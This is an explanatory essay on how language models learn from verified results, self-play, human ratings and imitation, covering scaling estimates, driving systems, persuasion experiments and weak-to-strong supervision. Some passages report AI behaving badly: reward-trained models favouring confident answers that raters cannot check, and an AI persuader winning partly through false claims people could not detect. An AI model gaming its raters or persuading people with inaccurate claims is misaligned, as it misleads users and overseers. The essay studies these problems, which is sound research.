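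*DeepSeek-R1* points out that unfinished solutions are also hard to judge, because a model may later revise or contradict what it has written. A program can instead finish a partial solution many times and count the successes, as AlphaGo's rollouts did, but this is expensive. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that searching this way used up to 20 million tokens, or about $100, for a single problem. R1-Zero's training used about 333,000 questions, counting repeats, so one such search per question would have cost about $33 million at that price. The search also kept abandoning steps that it had rated as very promising. The paper attributes this to the bonus for trying neglected steps, which had not been tuned much because each test was so slow and costly.

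Training on final answers gives a model some of the benefits of search with less computation, because the model can try alternatives within one long solution and the verifier checks only the final answer.

### Models that write their own problems

Training with a verifier can run out of good problems, just as pretraining can run out of good text. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one language model both invents problems and solves them. The system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, builds each problem from a short program, an input and the resulting output, and hides one of the three. If the program doubles a number and adds 1, the model might have to work out the output for an input of 3, find an input that gives 11, or write the program from a few examples. Python runs the program to check the answer.

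The model earns a reward for each problem it invents:

r_propose = 1 − (share of attempts that succeed), or 0 if all attempts succeed or all fail

If the model solves its own problem in two of eight attempts, it receives a reward of 0.75 for inventing that problem. If it succeeds in seven of eight, the reward is only 0.125. The formula steers the model towards problems it can solve only occasionally.

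Two versions of the system, each with 7 billion weights, raised their average mathematics scores by 10.9 and 15.2 points, although they had practised only on programs. The gains grew with size, from 5.7 points overall for a 3-billion-weight coding model to 13.2 for a 14-billion-weight one. "Zero" refers only to the training problems, since Zhao and colleagues started from models already pretrained on human text and code.

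In 2025, researchers at Meta applied a similar idea to software in a method called Self-play SWE-RL. A coding model with 32 billion weights inserts bugs into working programs and learns to repair them, with the programs' tests as the verifier. The model gained about 10 points on a standard benchmark of real software repairs. It, too, had been pretrained, and people had written the programs it broke.

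Inventing useful problems is harder than generating games of Go. The rules of Go make every game valid, an equally strong opponent keeps the games at the right difficulty, and winning is exactly the skill that the developers want. Invented problems have none of these guarantees. The Absolute Zero Reasoner uses Python to check that its problems are valid and a reward to keep them suitably difficult, but neither ensures that they are worth solving. For example, a program that multiplies two long numbers could earn a high reward because the model often gets the answer wrong, but practising on such programs might teach it little except multiplication.

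Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, faced this difficulty in full, because they started from random weights and trained on no human text. One network, the generator, writes short programs in a tiny programming language, and a second network, the learner, is trained to predict their output. The researchers first considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict, but a program can make its output arbitrarily hard to predict by adding random numbers, which teach the learner nothing.

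Instead, they rewarded a program if learning from its output would move the learner's weights in roughly the same direction as its recent updates. Output that the learner has mastered barely changes its weights, and random output changes them in no consistent direction, so both get little reward. With this reward, the generator found programs for the Fibonacci numbers and other well-known sequences within about 500 rounds. Drawing programs at random would have taken more than 53,000 rounds on average.

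The learner improved at predicting data it had never trained on. Its errors on text, images, speech and music fell steadily as the researchers used more computing power, following a formula like those for ordinary pretraining. It could also learn simple tasks, such as reversing a string, from a few examples in its input. But all the networks had fewer than 25 million weights, and the researchers used some real text and DNA data to choose the training settings. A simpler method that trained on artificial grammars did better on text and code.

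Cowsik and colleagues don't expect self-play to replace human data. Self-play can teach general patterns such as copying and repetition, but a model still has to learn facts about the world from real-world data.

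## What it costs to learn from results instead of examples

A language model that learns from checked results can keep improving after the human examples run out, but it has to do far more work for each thing it learns. Some researchers therefore expect progress to slow above human level. They argue that results carry very little information, that adding computation to reinforcement learning improves models too little, or that training data better than the best human work will be hard to make.

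### Bits per attempt

Information theory measures how much we learn from an event by how unlikely it was. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries 1 bit and a one-in-eight event carries 3. In his essay for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, Ord uses this measure to compare the most a model can learn from one token of text with the most it can learn from the result of one task.

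At the start of pretraining, the next token could be almost any of 50,000 to 100,000 possibilities, so it carries about 16 bits. This falls to about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is, and Ord estimates that it falls to about 3 once the model can also guess well from context. He checked this against GPT-4, which by his figures trained on about 10¹³ tokens and has weights that can hold about 3 × 10¹³ bits, or 3 bits per token. That is only the network's capacity, so the true figure may be lower. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 on OpenAI's code is about 1.3 bits per token (assuming natural logarithms), and some of that is randomness that no model could predict.

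Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a verifier checks its answer. The verdict provides at most 1 bit of information, while the same length of unfamiliar text, at 3 bits a token, would have provided up to 30,000. The gap grows with the length of the task. Ord guesses that a model writes about a million tokens for software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, which makes the ratio about three million to one.

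A verdict is worth a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in the result is

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

When a model succeeds on 1% of its attempts, each success provides 6.6 bits of information, and each failure provides only 0.014 bits because failure is the expected result. The average is about 0.08 bits per attempt, so at 10,000 tokens an attempt, the model writes about 124,000 tokens for each bit.

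| Chance of success | Bits from learning whether the answer was right | Bits from seeing the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.014 |

The last column follows a comparison for one-token answers in an essay by Dwarkesh Patel for the Dwarkesh Podcast. Patel argues that a model spends most of its training time in the upper rows. If each tenfold rise in the success rate takes about the same computation, the model needs four equal stretches to get from 0.001% to 10%, and only then learns nearly as much from results as it would from answers.

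Self-play avoids this problem because two equal players each win half the time. Developers of language models can imitate it by choosing harder problems as the model improves, but not when the aim is reliability. Ord points out that many practical uses need success rates above 99%, and at that level a result again provides less than a tenth of a bit of information.

The verdicts in a real training run contain very little information. DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million solutions during reinforcement learning, so the verdicts on them held at most about 5.3 million bits, or 660 kilobytes. Its base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which is about 5.5 terabytes at 3 bits each. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reinforcement learning took 100,000 processor-hours, or 3.75% of the computation used for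 pretraining. Pretraining therefore offered roughly 300,000 times as much information per processor-hour. Yet the feedback from reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's AIME score about fivefold.

### Why a few bits can be enough

Ord gives several reasons for caution about his own argument. His figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less than the limit from text. Developers can also give partial credit, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. Some bits are also more useful than others. The exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board takes many bits to specify and is of little use, while knowing whether an attempt succeeded nearly always helps.

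*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), by a blogger who at first agreed with Ord, develops this last point. Reinforcement learning often brings strong gains in as few as ten steps, which would be almost impossible in pretraining. Training a model to copy its own successful attempts gives it a correction for every token, so by the information argument it should work far better than reinforcement learning, which gives a single verdict per attempt. In practice it works worse. The blogger concludes that this is because copying trains the model to predict every token, including the many that don't affect whether the solution works, while reinforcement learning trains it only to succeed. Another possible reason is that copying uses only the successes, whereas reinforcement learning also pushes the model away from its failures.

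The blogger accepts that a few bits can change a model only slightly. A model could not learn English from verdicts, and it learns nothing from a task that it always fails. Developers therefore often add a stage called mid-training, which trains the model on text resembling the task until it sometimes succeeds. This fits the finding by Vergara-Browne and colleagues that a 151-kilobyte program can be enough to bring out strong performance in a pretrained model. By that standard, 660 kilobytes is plenty if the model has already learned most of what it needs in pretraining.

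Ord guesses that the shortage of information limits the breadth of a system's abilities, not their depth. DeepMind had hoped that its Atari system would use what it learned from one game in others, but training on one game usually made it worse at learning the next. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that developers never had in mind, so GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that surprised even the people who released them. Ord expects fewer such surprises from reinforcement learning.

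Later experiments partly support him. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many tests in other subjects, one model got better and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not help everywhere. Skills sometimes carry over from one subject to another, but not reliably.

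Tree search extracts more information from each game. In the example with moves A, B and C, the network's probabilities were 50%, 30% and 20%, and the search's visit shares, which serve as the training target, were about 28%, 55% and 17%. By relative entropy, the standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, that target carries about 0.2 bits. A game with 150 such moves would supply about 32 bits, compared with 1 for the result, and each bit concerns a particular move. The search evaluated about 1,000 positions to produce each target, so it yields less information per evaluation than the results do, but its signal is much less noisy.

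### Ord's scaling estimate

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord tried to measure how much computation reinforcement learning needs, using charts that OpenAI published when it announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The charts showed how the model's AIME score rose with computation. Using 100 times as much computation for reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while using 100 times as much for inference raised it from about 20% to 80%.

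The line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so Ord concludes that the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in computation. Matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. A later OpenAI chart, covering the training of both o1 and its successor o3, shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. Exact readings of the two charts imply that going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,000 times more computation on one and 7,000 times more on the other, which Ord rounds up to 10,000.

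Comparisons between models fit the same pattern. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much reinforcement learning training as o1, and o3 matched o1's results with about a third as many tokens. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, which would be consistent with another tenfold increase in training, but Ord had no figure for GPT-5.

Each GPT generation used about 100 times more pretraining than the last, and he then asks how much more reinforcement learning would match that jump. He takes 1,000 times more inference as the equivalent, so his rule gives a million times more reinforcement learning. That estimate is sensitive to the exchange rate between training and inference, because any error in the rate gets squared. Jones's rate from the game Hex would give about 50,000 times instead.

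Reinforcement learning was still good value at first, because spending on it started from almost nothing. The table shows the total cost of training after each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

| Reinforcement learning, as a multiple of pretraining | Total training computation | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
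| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

In July 2025, xAI published a chart suggesting that its Grok 4 model had already reached the third row. From there, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total cost of training by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten. Ord calculates that another million-fold increase would require replacing every processor in xAI's data centre with five data centres and running them on five years of the world's electricity. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 before cheap scaling ended. After that, most gains would have to come from longer reasoning, which users pay for each time they use the model.

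### Slopes and starting points

Ord links these poor returns to the shortage of information, but a shortage that stays constant can't explain them. Suppose a score rises with the logarithm of computation C:

score = a + b · log₁₀ C

If reinforcement learning always needed k times as much computation for the same effect, the formula would become

score = (a − b · log₁₀ k) + b · log₁₀ C

A constant 10,000-fold waste moves the whole line down but leaves its slope b unchanged. It would explain why reinforcement learning needs so much computation to get started, but not why each further tenfold increase in computation brings a smaller gain than it does in pretraining. The smaller gains would require the waste to grow as training goes on.

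The computation per training step probably does grow, because solutions get longer during training, as R1-Zero's did. If their length rises in proportion to the number of steps, total computation rises with the square of that number. A hundred times more computation then allows only ten times more steps, which halves the slope. This could account for part of the difference between reinforcement learning and pretraining, but Ord's million-fold figure requires a slope three times shallower. Overfitting may account for some of the rest. If developers use more and more computation on the same problems, the model learns those problems instead of the general skill. They can correct this by adding new problems, which becomes better value as computation takes up more of the budget.

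Developers can also limit the length of solutions. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the company penalised long reasoning while training the model. On tests such as AIME, the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve the problems in far fewer tokens, and then improved further by lengthening its solutions again. So reinforcement learning doesn't always have to raise the cost of using a model.

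Epoch AI agrees with Ord that more inference is often the cheaper choice for tasks a model can already solve that way. But reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks that they could not do before with any amount of inference, and a comparison of slopes on AIME leaves this out. Epoch AI also considers the data thin, since Ord read his slopes from a few points on charts whose scales OpenAI had mostly left unlabelled. (One version of the o1 chart does give relative amounts of computation, and it confirms the 100-fold range.)

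Epoch AI's main objection is that the slope depends on the training method. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, an improved recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO on comparable tests. If OpenAI's recipe improved as much, reinforcement learning would gain about as much from each tenfold increase in computation as inference does, and Ord's factor of 10,000 would fall to about 100. Those experiments used much less computation than o1 and o3, so they show only that the slope can change. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning in 2024, when it was a small part of the company's costs.

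### Measured scaling laws

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 processor-hours testing how the pass rate on mathematics problems rises during reinforcement learning. They fitted it with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, C_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose R₀ is 20%, A is 80% and B is 1. The pass rate is then 25% at a tenth of C_mid, 50% at C_mid, 75% at ten times C_mid and 79% at a hundred times. With computation on a logarithmic scale, the middle of the curve looks like a straight line, as in OpenAI's charts, and the curve then flattens as it nears A.

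The researchers trained a model with 8 billion weights for 100,000 processor-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. The ceiling on performance depended on how the model was trained. The programs that write solutions and the programs that update the weights calculate slightly different probabilities, and in one test, more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and passed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the computation. A plateau may therefore come from the training method or the size of the model, just as KataGo's plateau came from its learning rate.

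In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, an S-curve and a straight line both fitted the first 200 training steps almost perfectly. They then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the computation. The model trained only on mathematics stayed close to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off, as the S-curve predicted. Predictions were also more reliable for mathematics than for programming and planning. A developer therefore can't tell from a good fit to early training whether the gains are about to stop.

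Pretraining affects these returns too. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this in chess, where small models are cheap to train. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games from Lichess, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution. Within the range they tested, the results followed

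R = R_ref + B · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

where R_ref is the success rate at a reference amount of computation, C_ref, and B is the gain from each tenfold increase. Models with a lower pretraining loss had a higher R_ref, and the rank correlation was between 0.93 and 0.99. Models that had trained on more human games also had a larger B, so they gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. The researchers found the same pattern in a language model with 1 billion weights that they trained on mathematics.

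Better imitation therefore reduces the compute needed to learn from results. If this holds for the largest models, the drop in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 should have let its models gain more from the same amount of reinforcement learning. Ord's figures come from models built before that drop.

Shen and colleagues also looked for the best split of a given budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For their 20-million-weight model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew, because further pretraining brought diminishing gains. Those shares are for the success rate on one attempt; with 16 attempts, extra pretraining was often the better use of the budget.

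On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted a correct move that the model had given a probability below 5%, and sometimes strengthened a wrong move.

Companies have since reported long runs of steady gains. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports scores that rose linearly with the logarithm of computation over thousands of training steps. The model had seen no worked reasoning from other models before reinforcement learning began, and it reached 97.0% on the 2025 AIME. Meta found a similar straight line for Muse Spark, whether the model had one attempt at each problem or 16, and the gains carried over to tasks outside the training set. Meta plotted its results against training steps, so if the solutions also grew longer, the line would be shallower when plotted against computation.

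All these laws imply diminishing returns, since each equal gain takes ten times the resources of the last, but the same is true of pretraining and self-play. None of the formulas includes human performance.

### Data better than the best human work

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, gives a reason for a slowdown at human level in particular. His September 2026 essay considers whether a shortage of data would stop what he calls a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research improve their own software faster and faster.

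Davidson defines a "human-quality ceiling" as roughly the best data that developers can easily get from human experts or from things that experts have built. Below the ceiling, the quality they need already exists, so they can improve their data by filtering out bad text or paying experts for demonstrations. OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models for this purpose. The company Mechanize turns software written by human programmers into training tasks in which a model has to rebuild it.

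Above the ceiling, developers can't extract any more capability from existing data, so they have to construct better data. A model might think about a problem for a very long time, and the next model could train on the answer. Developers might also invent tasks that require better software than anyone has written. Davidson thinks this is possible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it, and because some training tasks already produce data above the ceiling. But he expects it to take more work than extraction.

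Many forecasts, including Davidson's, assume that software will keep improving at its past rate. Experiments by Patel and Han suggest that much of the past improvement may have come from better data. If better data becomes harder to get, software will improve more slowly than those forecasts predict.

Davidson nevertheless expects a single, temporary slowdown. Suppose that each step of AI research would take 80% as long as the one before, but that the ceiling comes after step 1 and every step above it takes 50% longer than it otherwise would.

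| Step | Months without the handicap | Months with the handicap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (below the ceiling) | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 9.2 |

Progress slows between steps 1 and 2, and someone watching then might think it had reached a limit. After that, each step again takes 80% as long as the one before, because the handicap lengthens them all by the same factor.

The argument depends on the handicap staying the same. If it grew by a quarter at every step, it would exactly cancel the acceleration, and each step from the second onwards would take 14.4 months. Ord's argument gives a reason to fear such growth, since more advanced tasks usually take longer and so yield less information per unit of computation. Davidson would presumably reply that learning methods will improve as well. But he accepts that a shortage of computation could stop the acceleration, because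 some new methods work well only in larger training runs.

The ceiling may also have only a small effect. In many areas, the quality of training data has been approaching human level for some time. Davidson finds it plausible that software progress has not slowed in those areas, and says that if it hasn't, the effect can't be very large.

### Ideas that nobody has written about

Davidson describes a separate disadvantage, which he calls a paradigm tax. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it in different ways. If an AI system invents a replacement, no such material will exist for it. The system could match human researchers on the methods it learned from human data but fall below them on the ones it invented.

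People face a milder version of this problem. Davidson remarks that physicists understand general relativity far better now than Einstein did in 1917. But people need fewer examples than current models do to master a new idea. A few AI-written papers about a new method would not be enough to teach it to the next model. The system would have to write many varied explanations, exercises and programs, and models often learn less from such synthetic text than from human writing.

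A company would adopt a new method only if the benefit outweighed this tax. Progress would still be slower than without the tax, because the company would either bear it or pass over promising methods. Better ways of learning from a few examples would reduce the tax, and Davidson expects the problem to disappear once AI systems can learn a new idea as efficiently as people do. He would be surprised if the ceiling and the tax together more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion.

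## Tasks with no automatic check

A program can check who won a Go game or whether a formal proof is valid, but no rule decides whether someone has driven well, summarised a report fairly or chosen a good research question. Other tasks have a check that is slow, expensive or dangerous, such as waiting to see whether a patient recovers. In both cases, developers rely on people to show or judge what counts as success, so a system's progress may depend on how well people do that.

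### Driving

Copying human drivers leads to the same compounding errors as in the racing-kart example. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, found that plain imitation could not handle complex driving even with 30 million examples. They altered the recorded drives to create collisions and cars leaving the road, then penalised the network for such events. The resulting network drove a real car.

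A simulator can detect a crash, but it has no formula for good driving. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, therefore used results for safety and human examples for everything else. Their network learned to maximise

E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ · E[log π(a | s)]

The first term is the expected reward R over simulated drives, where γ makes later rewards count for less. The second is the usual imitation objective over recorded human drives, and λ sets its weight. The reward is zero while the car stays at least a metre from other vehicles and from the edge of the road. It falls to −1 if the car touches another vehicle or reaches the edge, and to −2 if the car is a metre off the road. The reward doesn't cover lanes, speed or traffic lights, so the network had to learn about those from people.

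The recordings covered more than 100,000 miles in San Francisco and were cut into 10-second scenes. A separate network ranked the scenes by how likely an existing Waymo planner was to crash or nearly crash in them. The table gives results for networks trained on the hardest 10% of scenes. A failure means the car collided or left the road.

| Training | Failures in the hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes | Distance covered, compared with the human driver |
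|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded actions | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation while driving in the simulator | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the combined network failed 38% less often than the better of the two imitators. Human examples of dangerous situations are scarce, but the network can still learn from the reward what to avoid. Over all scenes, the better imitator failed slightly less often than the combined network. The combined network also covered less distance, which gives a car fewer chances to crash, so some of its advantage may come from caution. When Lu and colleagues added a small reward for progress, it drove much further without becoming much less safe.

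Reinforcement learning alone produced swerving and abrupt acceleration. In one scene, the car slowed down in the middle of an intersection and the vehicle behind ran into it. The other simulated vehicles only replayed their recorded movements, whereas a real driver might have braked in time.

### When success means fitting in

Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Self-play will teach a network one of these rules, but the reward doesn't favor the one that people use. A network that learns to keep left will pass copies of itself safely but crash into people who keep right. Go doesn't have this problem because one player's win is the other's loss, so a strategy that holds up against the best possible opponent holds up against everyone.

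Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human driving data it takes to correct this. They trained networks by self-play in a simulator, with a reward of +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Each network trained for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor.

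For some of the networks, they first trained a small imitator on human driving and then added a penalty to the self-play loss:

loss = (self-play loss) + λ · E[D(τ ‖ π)]

Here τ is the imitator, π is the network in training, and D is the relative entropy between their probabilities. The penalty applies in the situations that the network itself reaches. DAgger similarly has an expert label the positions that the learner reaches, but here the imitator takes the expert's place. If people keep right on the narrow road 99% of the time, a network that keeps left 99% of the time incurs a penalty of about 4.5λ, and one that matches people incurs none. Both get the same reward, so the penalty makes training favor the network that matches people.

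The researchers tested the networks on 10,000 new scenes in which the other road users repeated what people had done. They compared the networks with SMART, a leading imitation system, which got its own extra training in the simulator.

| Training | Human driving used | Collisions it caused with replayed people | Collisions with copies of itself | Scenes completed without any collision or leaving the road |
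|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 9.5% | 37.9% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 6.1% | 65.4% |
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 1.0% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.0% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 0.2% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% | 0.0% | 97.6% |

Adding thirty minutes of human driving data to self-play training cut the network's at-fault collisions by two-thirds. The share of scenes it completed safely barely changed, because it also left the road more often (1.4% of scenes, up from 0.6%). Its driving style changed more. Pure self-play produced fast, aggressive drivers that drove through narrow gaps and finished a scene in 3.8 seconds on average. With human data, the cars took 6.4 seconds on average, kept longer distances and gave way at intersections. The share of at-fault collisions above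 15 miles an hour, where the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

Choosing between two workable conventions takes very little information, which may explain why half an hour was enough. Cornelisse and colleagues say the way the imitator improves the policy is still poorly understood. Even the networks without the penalty had some human help, since every scene started from recorded positions and destinations. Replayed drivers are also a poor substitute for people, who can react. In 200 especially difficult scenes, the networks trained with human data caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time.

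Developers can also write the conventions into the reward by hand. Cornelisse and colleagues point to GIGAFLOW, an earlier self-play system that needed nine separately tuned reward terms to drive naturally. People define good driving in both cases. AlphaGo Zero played better Go when it preferred corner sequences that no professional had known, but a car that invents its own way of crossing an intersection is dangerous, even if the method would work among copies of itself. A self-driving system can still outperform people by reacting faster or never losing attention.

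Some of the human data used to train a driving system can come from places other than where the car will drive. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes NOMAD, which adapts a driving system to a new city by self-play in simulators built from the city's maps. But if drivers there behave differently, maps alone wouldn't reveal their customs.

### Learning from human ratings

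For writing, the simplest replacement for a rule is a person's opinion. A rater reads two answers from a language model and picks the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the Elo formula in different units. A lead of 1 equals about 174 Elo points, or a 73% chance of winning. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers with high scores.

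Ratings can take a model past its raters because people have tacit knowledge that lets them recognise better work than they can produce. Cunningham compares this to an old finding that people are much better at recognising a word they have seen than at recalling it. Stiennon and colleagues used ratings to train a model whose summaries people preferred to human-written ones 70% of the time. In a 2023 study by Lee and colleagues, the figure was 80% for a model trained on human ratings and 79% for one trained on another language model's ratings. In both studies, it is unclear whether the human writers were aiming at what the raters wanted.

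A rating reflects what the rater notices. If raters like confident answers and can't check the facts, reinforcement learning on their ratings will favour confidence, which raises the score as much as accuracy would and is often easier to learn. Raters made the same mistake with the language models that copied ChatGPT's style, even though those models weren't trained on ratings.

### Persuasion

Persuasion is an unusual task because people's reactions are themselves the result. In 2023 Cunningham found no study in which language models clearly persuaded people better than humans did. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) now provides such evidence from four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale of 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a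 person or an AI model, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
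| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight paid hours to prepare and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for eight hours of coaching, during which they practised against the AI and read what it would have written in their place. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

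The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of text it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, so under those limits it was no better than the best people. Kosoy expected this kind of advantage on an imitation plateau, where developers run a copy of human ability faster than any person can work.

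The same experiments show why human reactions are a risky training signal. The number of factual claims in a conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups of persuaders, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People could barely tell which claims were false. The share of false claims correlated at only 0.05 with their feeling that the other side had lied, and false claims were linked as closely as true ones with feeling they had learned a lot. Training a model to maximise these reactions would do little to reward accuracy.

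The effects also faded over the next five to ten months, the AI's from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' to a level too small to detect. A developer who trained on immediate reactions would be rewarding effects that mostly don't last.

### A weaker supervisor

The difficulty grows once a model knows more than the people who rate it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this with a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one as its student. They trained the small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

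PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

The ceiling is the large model's score when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and the student scores 75%, then the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that only copied its supervisor would recover none of it.

When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between its supervisor and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. That rose to nearly 80% when the researchers changed the loss so that GPT-4 could keep a confident answer that its supervisor disagreed with. A student model can beat its supervisor because it learned much of what the task needs in pretraining, and the labels mainly show it which task to do. The student tends not to learn random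 mistakes in the labels at first, because they follow no pattern. It can learn consistent mistakes, just as averaging many people's answers leaves their shared errors in place.

Students recovered only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, the task closest to learning from ratings. GPT-2 is also an imperfect stand-in for human supervisors. Pretraining text contains many human mistakes but few of GPT-2's, so a strong model may find human supervisors' errors much easier to imitate.

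### When the answer key is human

Tests have the same weakness as ratings if people wrote the answers. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the key is right with probability q. A system that is right with probability p, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the key's, agrees with the key with probability

score = p · q + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The second term counts the questions that both got wrong. With a key that is right 90% of the time, the scores are:

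| True accuracy | Score against the key |
|---|---|
| 80% | 74% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 86% |
| 99% | 89.2% |
| 100% | 90% |

When the answer key contains errors, a system whose true accuracy rises from 90% to 99% makes a tenth as many mistakes but may gain only about 7 points on the test. An imitator that had learned the key's errors could score 100%. Anyone who trusted the key would conclude that the imitator was perfect and that a flawless system had levelled off.

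Cunningham gives the example of scans labelled by radiologists who each specialise in different patients. A network trained on all the labels could outperform any one radiologist, but a single radiologist marking its test would count many of its better answers as errors. In content moderation, the correct answer is often defined as whatever most paid raters chose, so a system can beat individual raters by being more consistent but can't beat the majority.

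Test builders now run into this problem regularly. In ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*, Florian Brand of the company Prime Intellect says that developers first had undergraduates write their questions, then doctoral students, then leading experts, and that the models now catch the experts' mistakes.

In October 2026 Microsoft published results for MAI-DxO, a system that starts with a short description of a patient, asks questions, orders tests and names a diagnosis. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult published cases, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference works. On 325 emergency cases the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

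The diagnoses for the emergency cases came from hospital records. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the cases and corrected 13 of the diagnoses, or 18%. If the remaining cases had uncorrected errors at the same rate, a system that was always right would score only about 82%, barely above MAI-DxO. The reviewers may have picked the doubtful cases, which would make the true error rate lower. These errors also lower the physicians' scores, so they can't explain a gap of more than 30 points.

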